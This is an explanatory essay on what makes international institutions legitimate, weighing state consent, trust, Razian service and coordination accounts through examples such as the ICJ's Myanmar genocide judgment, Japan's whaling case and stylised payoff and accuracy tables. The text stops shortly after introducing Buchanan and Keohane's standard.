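# Sources of legitimacy for international institutions: state consent, trust and membership

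## Legitimacy, authority and state consent

International institutions such as the United Nations Security Council, the World Trade Organization and the International Court of Justice issue decisions for states to follow, but no world government backs them. They draw most of their power from treaties, which ordinarily bind only the states that agree to them. A state's formal agreement to follow a rule or accept an institution's decisions is called state consent. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether consent gives the institution a right to direct the state, whether it shows that the state trusts the institution, and whether either of these makes the state more likely to obey.

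On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles legal disputes between states, ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It was the first time the Court had condemned a state for that crime (AFP, *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya*, 2026). The Court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and, according to EconoTimes, set a two-year deadline for a report on restitution and compensation (*ICJ Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide, Orders State Action*, 2026). By the next day Myanmar's government had dismissed the judgment as "unfair" (ABC News, *Myanmar dismisses the UN court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide*, 2026). A week after the judgment the country's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, said that his government would not accept measures it considered inappropriate (Barua,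 *Myanmar says it will not fully comply with ICJ ruling*, 2026).

In a sense, Myanmar agreed to these proceedings when it ratified the Genocide Convention in 1956. Article 9 of the Convention sends disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice, and Gambia brought its case under that article, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* by the UN's investigative body for Myanmar (IIMM).

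One could argue that Myanmar should comply because it gave its word, because a government ought to protect a persecuted minority whatever any court thinks, because the fifteen judges of the International Court of Justice are better placed than the accused to decide whether a genocide took place, or because other states may punish defiance. Only the first of these reasons involves consent. The ban on genocide binds Myanmar whether or not it consented, because it is one of the few rules, known as *jus cogens*, from which no state may exempt itself. The narrower question is why Myanmar should accept this Court's finding that it broke the ban, and this Court's choice of remedy.

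### Two senses of legitimacy

The Court would need legitimacy, a word with two senses that people often confuse. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, or at least a standing that gives others a moral reason to defer to it. It has perceived legitimacy when states, officials or citizens believe that it has that right. Myanmar's complaint of unfairness is evidence of how one government that had just lost perceived the Court's legitimacy. It doesn't settle whether the Court has the right that the government disputes. An institution can also be popular without having a right to anyone's obedience.

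John Tasioulas and Guglielmo Verdirame make much the same distinction, between *de jure* and *de facto* legitimacy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*. Their *de facto* sense, however, covers both how far states accept a norm and how far they comply with it. It is safer to separate belief from conduct, because if legitimacy includes compliance, the claim that legitimacy increases compliance is true by definition and cannot be tested. "Perceived legitimacy" is therefore best used only for the belief, and "compliance" for conduct that matches what a decision requires, whatever the motive.

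Philosophers also disagree about how much normative legitimacy requires of others. On the strong view, a legitimate institution's subjects have a moral obligation to do as it directs, though weightier considerations can sometimes override that obligation. N. P. Adams's *Institutional Legitimacy* argues that a legitimate institution has only a right to function without coercive interference. The argument starts from what people use the idea of legitimacy for. People disagree deeply about which goods to pursue and which institutions pursue them best, and if everyone obstructed the institutions they thought mistaken, none could work steadily enough to do any good. A standard for leaving institutions alone solves this problem, but only if it requires little. By that standard, Myanmar could ignore the Court's order and still respect the Court's legitimacy, as long as it did not try to stop the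 judges from working. This would not hold if a court that parties may ignore cannot function as a court. Disputes over the legitimacy of an institution that issues orders are about the stronger sense, an obligation to comply.

Legality differs from both senses. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) noted in advance that the judgment is final and cannot be appealed. That settles what the law requires but leaves open why a state has moral reason to comply. For centuries the law of nations upheld treaties that victors extracted by force, but few people would now say they gave the victors a right to rule.

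Legitimacy also differs from justice. EconoTimes reports that the vote on Myanmar's responsibility was nine to six. A judge in the minority on such a vote may think the judgment badly wrong and still hold that the parties must follow it. If only correct judgments deserved obedience, every losing party could decide the case again for itself. Adams's reasoning also applies here, because people who cannot agree on what justice requires need a less contested standard for living with the same institutions.

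Legitimacy is distinct from effectiveness, but effectiveness can be part of the case for it. An occupying army may keep order without any right to be there, and a court with every right to decide a case may be unable to enforce its decision. On some theories, however, an institution that achieves nothing cannot be legitimate for long. Joseph Raz's service conception, for instance, holds that an authority is legitimate when its subjects act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. A powerless institution will seldom meet that test.

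### What an authority claims

An authority claims the power to issue directives that its subjects should follow because it issued them. It does not have to persuade anyone of each directive's merits. Two ideas from legal philosophy make this account more precise.

A content-independent reason to follow a directive is one that does not depend on the directive's particular content. For example, a guest takes off her shoes because her host asks her to, and she would have had the same reason to keep them on if the host had asked for that instead. Such reasons have limits, which the host would exceed by asking for her wallet.

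An exclusionary reason, in Raz's term, is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a tennis player sees her shot land in, but the umpire calls it out. She plays the next point rather than weighing her own eyesight against the call and going with whichever seems stronger. She may still believe the ball was in, and may say so after the match, but she does not act on that belief during play.

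A threat makes one option worse, whereas advice gives a reason to believe something. A doctor's advice, for example, is a reason to believe that a treatment will help, and a patient who knows better can discount it. Tasioulas and Verdirame therefore doubt that an international body acquires authority merely by knowing more than its members, because such expertise bears on what states should believe, while an authority claims to settle what they should do.

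Governments sometimes give public reasons for obeying a ruling that don't depend on whether the ruling is correct. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic and ordered Japan to revoke its existing permits under the programme (Koh, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014). The same day, Japan's Chief Cabinet Secretary expressed disappointment and regret, but promised that Japan would abide by the judgment because of the importance it placed on the international legal order and the rule of law (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014). A press statement is weak evidence of motive, though, and Japan's deference had limits. Late that year it announced a new plan to take 3,998 minke whales over 12 years, and in 2015 it removed whaling from the court's jurisdiction (Legal Planet,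 *Japan removes whaling from ICJ jurisdiction*, 2015).

### How states consent

Samantha Besson, in *Consenting to International Law*, distinguishes three meanings of consent: a state of mind, the expression of that state of mind, and a normative power, which is the capacity to change one's own rights and duties by an act. Treaty law relies mostly on the third. A ratification binds the country even if the minister who deposits it has private misgivings. The formal act is therefore evidence that the state has taken on an obligation, but it is weak evidence of what anyone in the government thinks of the institution concerned.

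States can consent to a treaty in several ways. For a large multilateral treaty, delegations usually settle the text by consensus and their heads then sign it. As Pavel (2025) explains in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, signature alone does not bind a state. The state must also ratify the treaty by completing the procedure its constitution requires and then declaring that it will be bound. The United States helped negotiate the treaty that created the International Criminal Court but refused to ratify it. Pavel's explanation for such cases is that the officials who negotiate and the politicians who ratify may understand the national interest differently. A state that missed the signing can normally join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or alters a particular rule for that state, if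 the treaty permits one and the reservation does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

Under the optional clause of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, a state can also declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with other states that have done the same. Australia and Japan had both made such declarations, which allowed Australia to bring the whaling case against Japan.

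Transferring military command is the form of state consent that looks least like lawmaking. A government places some of its soldiers under a multinational commander, who may then direct them within agreed limits. The government may do this through an order down its own chain of command, without parliamentary ratification, even though the commander's later orders may put the soldiers' lives at risk.

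### Known rules and open-ended consent

When Myanmar ratified the Genocide Convention in 1956, it accepted a rule against genocide, which its officials could read beforehand. Through Article 9, it also agreed that the International Court of Justice would decide disputes under the Convention, though nobody could have known then who would sue, over what events, or what the judges would find or order. This is open-ended consent, meaning agreement to decisions whose content the state cannot know when it agrees. Joining the United Nations involves the same kind of consent on a larger scale. As Tasioulas and Verdirame observe, the UN Charter governs processes by which rules come into existence and develop, and these processes operate after a state has joined.

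States can accept a treaty's rules while objecting to a third party with the power to interpret them, as reservations to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties show. The convention regulates how states make treaties, and its Article 66 covers how to settle disputes about whether a treaty is invalid. Pavel reports that Article 66 has attracted more reservations than any other clause of the convention. In its reservation, Cuba objected that one party could submit a dispute to judicial settlement, arbitration or conciliation without the other's consent. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam are among the other states that registered reservations.

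Consent to a known rule and consent to future decisions differ in degree. Even a plain rule needs interpreting, and even a wide grant of power has limits. Article 9, for example, lets the Court decide disputes about the Genocide Convention but not about Myanmar's fisheries. But consent to a known rule resembles a contract, in which each side can inspect the terms and judge whether the bargain is worth having. A state that consents to future decisions has no terms to inspect and must rely on other things, such as how good the decision-maker is, how limited its powers are or how easily the state can leave. This kind of consent involves authority, because the state has agreed to follow directives it has not seen, and it may also involve trust.

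### The argument in three claims

In *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law*, the philosopher David Lefkowitz (2023) argues that a state has a duty to obey international law only if it will do better at realizing justice by following the law than by following its own judgment. Many theorists hold instead that only consent can explain why the fact that international law prohibits something is itself a reason not to do it. For Lefkowitz, consent is useful chiefly as a way of producing law that meets his condition. He suggests that in a few cases it may also have value in itself, as an expression of trust in the international political community or in an institution that exercises political authority.

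One can build a longer argument on that suggestion, and it breaks into three claims:

1. A state's consent to an institution expresses trust in it.
2. Trust expressed in this way adds to the institution's legitimacy.
3. Legitimacy makes states likelier to comply with what the institution decides.

Whether consent expresses trust is partly a conceptual question, which depends on what trust is (roughly, accepting exposure to another's discretion in the belief that the other will use it competently and in good faith) and on what it takes for an official act to express it. It is also a question of fact about each state and each act. A government may join an institution because an ally insisted, or because it would lose trade by staying out. Lefkowitz concedes this by referring to a "few cases", so the claim that consent in general expresses trust is broader than his.

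The claim that trust adds to an institution's legitimacy is a moral one if legitimacy means an actual right to rule. It also goes further than Lefkowitz, because an expression of trust can be valuable without enlarging the rights of whoever receives it. A patient's trust in a quack, for example, does not qualify the quack to operate. A defender of the claim has to explain what trust contributes that competence and fair procedure do not already supply.

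Whether legitimacy raises compliance is an empirical question, and the argument here can easily shift between two senses of the word. A right that no official recognizes cannot move any official to act, except by accident. The claim about compliance must therefore concern perceived legitimacy, whereas the previous claim concerned normative legitimacy. Connecting the two requires the further premise that the officials who decide whether to comply can tell when an institution has the right to rule, and care whether it does. Realists in international relations deny something close to this. They hold that states pursue advantage over one another and that moral standing does not drive what states do, as Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa describe the position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*.

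Any of the claims can be true while another is false. A state might trust a tribunal that deserves no trust, in which case its consent expresses trust but may add nothing to the tribunal's right to rule. Officials might obey a court because they believe in its authority, even though their country joined under pressure and never trusted it. Or the philosophical claims might all be true and the realists still right about behaviour, so that a court gains real standing from its members' trust but they stop obeying it as soon as a judgment harms their interests. Myanmar's defiance bears directly only on the claim about compliance, and a single case cannot refute even that, because a state can defy a court it regards as legitimate and a tendency to comply allows for exceptions.

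## Whether state consent alone can ground a duty to obey

Much legal writing assumes that ratifying a treaty is enough to give a state a duty to obey it. If that were true, an international institution would need neither the state's trust nor a good record to be owed obedience. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, traces the modern form of this idea to a puzzle about how a treaty can bind a sovereign state, which answers to nobody. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, answered in 1923 that the right to make such commitments is part of sovereignty. In 1927 it held that the rules of law binding on states "emanate from their own free will", a position known as voluntarism.

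Its roots are older. Jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries often reasoned about the law of nations by analogy with private law, and Besson counts state consent among those analogies. Guzman (2011), in *The Consent Problem in International Law*, notes that Hugo Grotius and other early writers modelled treaties on private contracts. Meanwhile philosophers were asking why anyone had to obey a king. Once they thought of people as born free, divine right no longer answered the question, and Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau looked for an answer in a social contract, as van Rooyen (2019), in *The Legitimacy of International Law*, recounts. Voluntarism treats states as these philosophers treated persons:

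1. States are free and equal, so none has a natural right to rule another.
2. A free agent comes under a duty to obey only by its own choice.
3. The members of a treaty chose to join it.
4. So the members have a duty to obey the treaty and the institutions it creates.

This argument has a gap, because the second premise makes choice necessary for a duty, whereas the conclusion requires choice to be sufficient. The voluntarist has to add that a free agent who chooses to submit to an authority always acquires a duty to obey it. Van Rooyen examines necessity and sufficiency separately, which is useful because they fail in different cases. Sufficiency is doubtful when a weak state signed under pressure, and necessity is doubtful when a state refuses to help with an urgent common task.

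### Whether a state resembles a free person

The first premise goes wrong in comparing a state to a person, though few people would want to restore a natural hierarchy among states. A person who makes a promise is the one who must keep it, but when a state ratifies a treaty, a few officials choose and millions of other people, some not yet born, must carry it out. According to the scholar Hedley Bull, whom Guzman quotes, many early modern Europeans still held that a treaty bound only the prince who made it, not his successors. By that rule, Min Aung Hlaing would owe nothing under a convention that Myanmar ratified in 1956. Modern law makes the state itself the promisor, so the duty outlasts the government, but the people who then bear it have even less claim to have chosen it.

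The claim that state consent alone can ground a duty to obey is weakest where the government doesn't represent its people. A junta can ratify a treaty as validly as a parliament can. Guzman calls this a serious problem for international law, but thinks the system has to treat governments as speaking for their citizens unless it examines how they govern at home. Van Rooyen concludes that a state's consent cannot make international law legitimate unless the individuals within the state have authorised it, arguably through democratic deliberation.

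When a democratic state consents to a treaty, majority rule binds even the citizens who opposed it and so did not consent. Besson infers that democracy rests on the equality of citizens, since a system that rested on their consent would require unanimity. A voluntarist can insist that the relevant free agent is the state, and that the choices of its individual citizens are irrelevant. But it is hard to see why a state's freedom should matter so much if not for the sake of the people who live in it.

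There may also be things that no state is free to sign away. John Stuart Mill argued that a person cannot use his freedom to sell himself into slavery. Besson holds, by analogy, that a state acting as a sovereign can consent only to what enhances its autonomy.

### Why choosing should create a duty

Suppose that Myanmar must accept the Court's jurisdiction because it agreed to. Lawyers base the duty to keep such an agreement on the rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept", which Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out. If that rule binds Myanmar only because Myanmar agreed to it, then that earlier agreement needs another agreement to make it binding, and so on without end. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that consent cannot explain why treaties are law, and Besson thinks the regress defeats any attempt to base the rule itself on consent.

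A voluntarist can stop the regress by saying that keeping one's word is a moral duty that binds without consent. This seems right, since promises between friends bind without any prior promise to keep promises. But then free agents have at least one duty they did not choose, so the second premise is false as a universal claim. There may be other such duties, and the duty not to commit genocide is an obvious candidate.

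Not every promise creates a duty, either. Raz's objection, which Besson takes up, is that one can consent to do wrong. Agreeing to a killing does not give a hired killer a moral duty to carry it out. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a milder case. Its members have consented to its practices and profit from them, but Guzman points out that the cartel harms most other states, whose consent it never sought. Whether a member has a moral duty to keep to its production quota depends partly on whether the cartel wrongs the buyers, which the members' consent cannot determine. Van Rooyen proposes an international "harm principle" to protect third parties better.

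Representative government will not always protect outsiders either. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, agrees with one of his critics that the institutions of rich democracies favour their own members, and that this bias has led these democracies to fail poor countries badly, for example by subsidising their own farmers. But he doubts that the bias is inherent in democracy. He argues that citizens care about distant compatriots partly because they have to negotiate with them over domestic law, and that fairer negotiation between states might extend that concern to people abroad.

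### Whether treaty members really choose

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises error, fraud, corruption and coercion as defects of consent. Ordinary hard bargaining is not among them, and it poses a difficulty for the third premise.

In the 1990s developing countries accepted an agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, that most of them would have preferred to avoid. Guzman gives two readings of this and does not choose between them. On the kinder one, rich countries offered better access to their markets in exchange for stronger patents and copyrights, and both sides gained. On the harsher one, poor countries could not keep what they already had. The new World Trade Organization was about to replace the existing trading system, and any country that refused TRIPS would be left out.

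A lack of acceptable alternatives does not in itself invalidate consent. A patient who will die without surgery can still validly consent to it. But the surgeon didn't cause her illness. On the harsher reading of TRIPS, the states that offered the deal had also removed the option of keeping the status quo, which brings the offer closer to a threat. Agreement shows only that a state preferred the treaty to the available alternatives. Each party to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, preferred its terms to more fighting but could still have thought them outrageous.

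Unequal bargaining power is a separate defect, since it can distort a deal that both sides are free to decline. Christiano observes that power in negotiation often follows wealth, and that the division between rich and poor states matches the one between former colonisers and the countries they dominated. A treaty made without force or lies may still give nearly all the gains to the side that had less to lose by walking away.

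Consent should also be informed, and that condition is harder to meet when consent is open-ended. Guzman says that a government that loses a case at the World Trade Organization did not consent to the result, as its decision to litigate shows. It did, however, consent to the procedure. In the same way, two companies that agree to arbitration each accept that they may lose, and neither can complain afterwards that it never agreed to the particular award. Open-ended consent goes further in the European Union, where the Treaty of Lisbon of 2009 widened the range of matters that ministers can decide by qualified majority, so a member may acquire duties that it voted against.

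Consent to a procedure can create a duty to obey, but it explains less of that duty as the institution's power grows. The parties' agreement accounts for most of the authority of arbitrators who interpret a single contract. But an institution may make new rules for decades on subjects its founders never discussed. The original signature does little to explain why today's government should follow those rules, unless remaining a member when it could leave counts as continuing consent. States seem aware of this, since Guzman finds that they delegate such rulemaking only with great reluctance.

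### When one state refuses

Unanimity is sometimes easy to reach. In 1874 the Treaty of Bern set up what became the Universal Postal Union, so that a letter needed stamps only from the country where it was posted. Every country wanted to send and receive mail, and the union had 191 members by the time Guzman wrote. Unanimity is harder to reach when a rule would do a great deal of good but leave one state worse off.

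Guzman's example is a state whose industry pollutes its neighbour. Adding a second neighbour and invented figures illustrates the problem. State A lies upstream of B and C. Pollution controls would cost A 6 units, and cleaner water would be worth 2 units to A and 5 each to B and C. Each state's payoff is zero if nothing changes.

| | Controls, no payment | B and C each pay A 2.5 | B and C each pay A 4.5 |
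|---|---|---|---|
| State A | −4 | +1 | +5 |
| State B | +5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| State C | +5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +6 | +6 | +6 |

The first arrangement is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the winners gain more than the loser loses. It isn't a Pareto improvement, which would leave nobody worse off, so A, the loser, will veto it. The second arrangement would benefit all three states, but A may hold out for the third, and B and C may reject those terms. Or B may refuse to pay anything, hoping that C will pay 4.5 alone, which would still leave C half a unit ahead. If C reasons the same way, nobody pays, the river stays dirty, and one state's refusal has prevented a gain for all three.

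A deal is still likely with three states, but Guzman worries that bargaining grows much harder as the number of parties rises. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War. Its successor had 153 members by 2011, and the round of talks begun ten years earlier showed no sign of ending. Linking issues can break a deadlock caused by holdouts, as it did with TRIPS. On the harsher reading of TRIPS, however, linkage may also work by leaving reluctant states no real alternative to agreeing, which makes their consent doubtful.

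This objection bears on whether consent is necessary and does not affect the duties of states that have agreed. A voluntarist might accept the loss of 6 units to keep neighbours from ruling one another, and might add that a larger total does not entitle B and C to impose a loss of 4 on A. That defence would be persuasive if A's conduct affected only A. But A is polluting other people's water, and requiring A's consent to any change protects whatever A was already doing. Guzman also notes that almost no other system of government works by unanimity. People would think a unanimity rule undemocratic in a national legislature, because it would give a small group power over everyone else.

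Guzman would keep consent, which he regards as the best available evidence that a rule will do more good than harm. He proposes only that states give more weight to "soft law", the non-binding norms that tribunals and international organisations produce, and expect one another to comply with it. This may help, but it leaves open which refusals deserve respect.

### Fair negotiation and unreasonable refusal

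Christiano argues that every state has a moral duty to pursue certain aims in cooperation with others: peace and security, protection from the gravest human rights abuses, the avoidance of environmental disaster, the relief of severe poverty, and a decent system of trade. Nearly all states have formally accepted these aims. They disagree, often reasonably, about how to achieve them, because nobody knows for certain what ends poverty, for example. States should therefore be free to decline a particular scheme and try another.

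Christiano calls that freedom a qualified immunity from obligation. A state that refuses in good faith, on grounds about which reasonable people can differ, acquires no duty, provided that it proposes a feasible alternative. A state loses this immunity if it merely wants to benefit from the efforts of others, or if it relies on beliefs that the overwhelming majority of informed scientists reject, such as the denial that humans are changing the climate. It also loses the immunity if its refusal would defeat the shared aim. For instance, if one group of states adopted its own standards for fixing borders, the confusion might cause a war, even if those standards would be better if everyone used them. Other states may then pressure the refusing state, or perhaps coerce it, when that is proportionate and prudent.

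On this view, A's refusal to clean up the river would not count if the pollution threatened a disaster and A simply did not want to share the burden. A could still refuse if it had a cheaper way of cleaning the water, or if the harm were too slight to involve any of the mandatory aims.

Christiano also requires fair negotiation, as well as the absence of force and deceit. States must have equal bargaining power, or power in proportion to their populations and to what they have at stake. He argues that states are still the institutions that best hold power to account, so a treaty gives ordinary people a say only if their governments represent them and can bargain on fair terms. He concedes that the world cannot fully meet this standard without redistributing wealth. In the meantime, poor states can form coalitions, much as workers form unions, and open multilateral conferences can embarrass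 rich states into dropping their worst demands.

Christiano lets the community of states judge whether a refusal is unreasonable, but that community includes the states that want the scheme and some that could profit from coercing the state that refuses. He recognizes the danger of "neo-imperial imposition" when powerful states press others to cooperate, but he does not describe in detail an institution that would prevent it. His account also changes the role of consent, since a state that refuses unreasonably may face coercion because of a moral aim it already had. Consent is still a source of authority over the states that give it, but only if the terms are fair and the purpose is worthy, and consent cannot itself make them so.

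### Consent as an exception

Besson holds that international law has authority, where it does, chiefly because it coordinates states that have a duty to act together but disagree about how. Consent does not create that authority, though a democratic state's refusal to consent can exempt that state. Similarly, in a country that excuses conscientious objectors, an objector's refusal releases him from service, but the other conscripts' duty to serve does not come from their willingness.

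The exemption rests on a limit that Raz places on authority. On some matters, it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. A matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose on their own, but that would not give the matchmaker the right to choose for them. Besson thinks that democratic self-government makes this limit especially important for states. There is no world democracy in which people could have an equal voice, so the nearest substitute is to give each democratic people, through its state, an equal power to decline.

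The exemption does not cover basic political equality or the most fundamental human rights, and the state must exercise it freely, fairly and with adequate information. Treaty reservations show why these limits matter. Suppose a state ratifies a human rights treaty but attaches a reservation that the treaty does not permit. A strict voluntarist would say that the state agreed to the treaty only with the reservation, so removing the reservation leaves no agreement. Human rights courts and committees usually hold the state to the whole treaty, and critics accuse them of imposing law without consent. Besson replies that the courts and committees may be justified where core rights, such as freedom from torture, are at stake, because the duty never came from consent.

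Besson's account escapes the regress and explains why a dictator's refusal should carry less weight than a parliament's, but it has two awkward results. First, if only democracies can use the exemption, they may decline a new rule while undemocratic states cannot, so the peoples of undemocratic states lose a protection because they already lack one at home. Besson softens this a little by describing all states as potential democracies, but a state below the minimum standard still cannot claim the exemption. Second, if consent only removes duties, a weak state that signed under pressure cannot escape its duty merely by showing that its consent was defective. It would have to show that the pressure damaged the law's independent claim to authority.

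### The political autonomy of peoples

An autonomy-based account of legitimacy offers those peoples more protection. It holds that institutions are legitimate when they protect individual freedom and a people's ability to govern itself. A people under a dictator has little ability to govern itself, but rule by outsiders would not provide it, and colonial powers often claimed to be preparing others for freedom. The account therefore respects the equal sovereignty of states, including undemocratic ones, as a protection against foreign domination, and it values state consent as part of that protection.

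Consent might matter more between states than within them. No country was founded with the consent of every inhabitant, and a government can become legitimate over time even if it didn't begin that way. But when states create an international institution, political communities already exist, each with its own laws and at least the possibility of self-government. An institution that overrode them at its founding would damage what it is supposed to protect. Other tests of legitimacy are of little use at that point, because the new institution has no democratic procedure yet and no results to judge it by.

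The result is a presumption in favour of state consent, which a sufficiently important purpose can override. A body with narrow powers and an urgent task, such as limiting global warming, might be legitimate without every state's agreement, but one with wide powers would need a stronger justification. The presumption does not specify how urgent a purpose must be, and disputes over this are likely because a state that wants to override another's refusal will call its purpose urgent. The presumption also relies on governments to protect their people, although a government may be its people's main oppressor. Relying on them may be the lesser evil, but a dictator's consent is poor evidence that the people have exercised any autonomy.

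### What remains of consent as a ground

Consent can still create a limited duty. Imagine two states with the same quarrel and the same reasons to settle it, only one of which has promised to accept a court's ruling. If both ignore the ruling, only that state has broken its word to the other parties. This difference is hard to explain away, even if Lefkowitz is right that consent does not ground a general duty to obey international law. It holds only if the state promised on tolerably fair terms, through a government with some claim to speak for its people, and without undertaking to wrong anyone else. Van Rooyen likewise allows that consent may be enough when it comes from sufficiently democratic states.

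Such a promise is weaker than the authority that institutions claim. States owe it to one another, and the recipients of a promise can generally release the promisor from it. A contract changes its signatories' duties without making them lawmakers. Besson uses this distinction to separate treaties as bargains from treaties as law.

Whether consent is necessary depends on the kind of rule. Van Rooyen thinks it may be necessary for the law of cooperation, which organises joint projects, but not for the law of coexistence, which keeps states from harming one another. A state wrongs nobody by declining to join a shared research programme, but it cannot exempt itself from the ban on genocide by refusing consent. Some joint projects, such as pursuing Christiano's mandatory aims, are urgent enough to be duties, and a state needs a good reason to refuse them.

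Myanmar's ratification of the Genocide Convention helps explain why it owes the other parties an answer at the International Court of Justice rather than before some other body. It does less to explain why nine judges' view of what happened to the Rohingya should override the government's own.

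## Legitimacy judged by results and institutional standards

One reason to prefer the judges' view to the government's is that the judges are more likely than the accused to get the facts right. This reason doesn't depend on what Myanmar signed. If the judges are more likely to be right, Myanmar would better fulfil its existing duty to protect the Rohingya by following the Court's view than its own. Raz's service conception, the main rival to the view that legitimacy comes from consent, rests on this kind of reasoning.

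Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, sets out the two conditions under which Raz thinks an authority is legitimate:

1. The normal justification condition: the subject would conform better to the reasons that apply to it anyway, apart from the authority's directives, if it intended to be guided by those directives than if it did not.
2. The independence condition: on the matters in question, conforming to reason is better than deciding for oneself without an authority's help.

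When an authority meets both conditions, the subject has a duty to do as it directs, even if the subject believes it has a better reason to do something else. The normal justification condition compares a policy of following the authority with a policy of not following it, so a single mistake by the authority does not release a state from the duty. The independence condition rules out the matchmaker's authority.

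In *The Service Conception*, Kirby also lists a dependence condition, which says that directives should rest on the reasons that already apply to their subjects. Judges who voted according to their governments' alliances would therefore misuse their position, even if they usually reached the right result.

An institution may meet these conditions only in some fields or only for some states. Tasioulas and Verdirame point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this could support a familiar claim of American exceptionalism, that the rules on the use of force should not bind the United States because it can use its power to advance justice in ways other states cannot. A poor state might similarly argue that a trade or environmental rule should not bind it because the burden is too heavy. The conditions depend on the facts about a state, not its beliefs about itself, but states are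 likely to claim such exceptions more often than they deserve them.

### How an international body could qualify

An international institution can pool knowledge from many countries. Tasioulas and Verdirame doubt that expertise alone gives an institution authority, but expertise matters when a state already has a duty it can fulfil only by getting the facts right. For example, a state that must not poison its neighbour's water has a reason to follow whoever is best at identifying which plants would poison it.

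The quality of a decision also depends on how the institution handles evidence and on who decides. Tasioulas and Verdirame cite a study finding that judges of the International Court of Justice tend to take sides in disputes much as their home states vote in the UN General Assembly. This finding weakens the case for deferring to the Court but may not defeat it, because the Court only has to judge better than the government that would otherwise decide, and that government is a party to the dispute.

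An international institution can also qualify as legitimate by resisting domestic pressure. Lefkowitz observes that national officials generally know little about the interests of people abroad and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens unjustly. For example, a minister who closes a polluting factory near the border may lose its workers' votes and gain none from the people downstream in the neighbouring country. An international official may be no wiser than the minister, but she can be fairer because those workers cannot remove her. She may still face other pressures, particularly from the states that fund her organisation.

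Besson (2009), in *The Authority of International Law*, relies mainly on coordination to explain why international law has authority. She borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea of a matter of common concern, on which it is better for a group to accept a single answer than for each member to decide for itself. For example, ships need a common frequency for distress calls, but almost any frequency will do. Once others are likely to follow an authority, each state has a reason to follow it too. A state can still have this reason when it disagrees with the authority's answer, provided that having one answer matters more than which answer it is.

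### An inspectorate that is usually right

Suppose that states have a duty to prevent industrial accidents from harming people across their borders. One state has 100 facilities, 20 of them dangerous. An international inspectorate classifies 90 of the 100 correctly as safe or dangerous, and the state's own agency classifies 75 correctly. Their results might overlap like this:

| | Agency right | Agency wrong |
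|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate right | 65 | 25 |
| Inspectorate wrong | 10 | 0 |

The government cannot see this table and knows only that the two bodies disagree about 35 facilities. It gets 75 facilities right if it always backs its own agency and 90 if it always defers to the inspectorate.

A government that overrides the inspectorate only where its own agency seems surest gains accuracy only if the agency is right in more than half of those cases. The agency is right in just 10 of the 35 disagreements. Suppose the government overrides the inspectorate ten times and is right four times. It gains four correct classifications, loses six and ends with 88. Weighing the inspectorate's finding against its own view each time therefore loses part of the benefit of deferring to it, which is why Raz treats a legitimate directive as an exclusionary reason. The government should still point out a mistake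 it can identify reliably, such as a report on a plant that closed last year.

The state's consent does not affect these numbers. A neighbour that refused to sign the treaty but has an equally good agency would also improve from 75 to 90 by deferring, so it has the same reason to defer. A state whose agency gets 95 right would do worse by deferring. If it has ratified the treaty, it may owe the other parties compliance because it promised, but the inspectorate's accuracy gives it no duty to comply. Besson notes that Raz accepts consent as a source of authority only if the institution independently meets the other conditions of legitimacy. On this view, ratification could not give authority to an inspectorate that was usually wrong.

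The independence condition limits what the inspectorate may decide. It may decide which plants endanger foreigners, because being right about that matters more than a country deciding for itself. Whether the country should have a chemical industry at all is different, because its people may reasonably want to make that choice themselves, even if foreign economists would choose better.

### When the body needs recognition

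The example assumes that the inspectorate is accurate whatever states think of it. Suppose it has to trace equipment across borders, so it needs shipping records and access to sites in many countries. It classifies 90 facilities correctly if most states recognise it, but 60 if only a few do. In the second case, every state with an agency that gets 75 right should ignore the inspectorate.

Consent has instrumental value here because it helps create the conditions under which states should defer to the inspectorate. Without a treaty, each state may wait for the others to cooperate, and the inspectorate may never become good enough to deserve their cooperation. Ratification is public, so each state can see who else has joined, and a treaty can provide that it takes effect only once enough states have ratified it. In *Law Beyond the State*, Besson objects to critics who treat consent only as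 a justification of authority and so neglect roles like this one.

States can also reach the threshold without consent. They might start sending records out of habit, or because a large trading partner does. Besson writes that consent can enhance coordination but is not necessary for it. Once most states recognise the inspectorate, the remaining states face the original choice between 90 and 75. They should defer even though they never agreed, because other states' consent has made the inspectorate reliable.

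An institution can also be recognised as legitimate without helping its subjects. *Comment on Lefkowitz, Philosophy and International Law*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, warns that emphasising subjects' beliefs about legitimacy may distract from whether an authority helps them. If the inspectorate used bad methods, universal recognition would give it access to more records, but it would still misread them.

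### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Raz held that subjects must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could rely on it only by luck. Kirby asks whether legitimacy also requires a reliable belief that its other conditions hold. Since the legitimacy of real institutions can't be read off directly, states and citizens need signs that they can check from outside.

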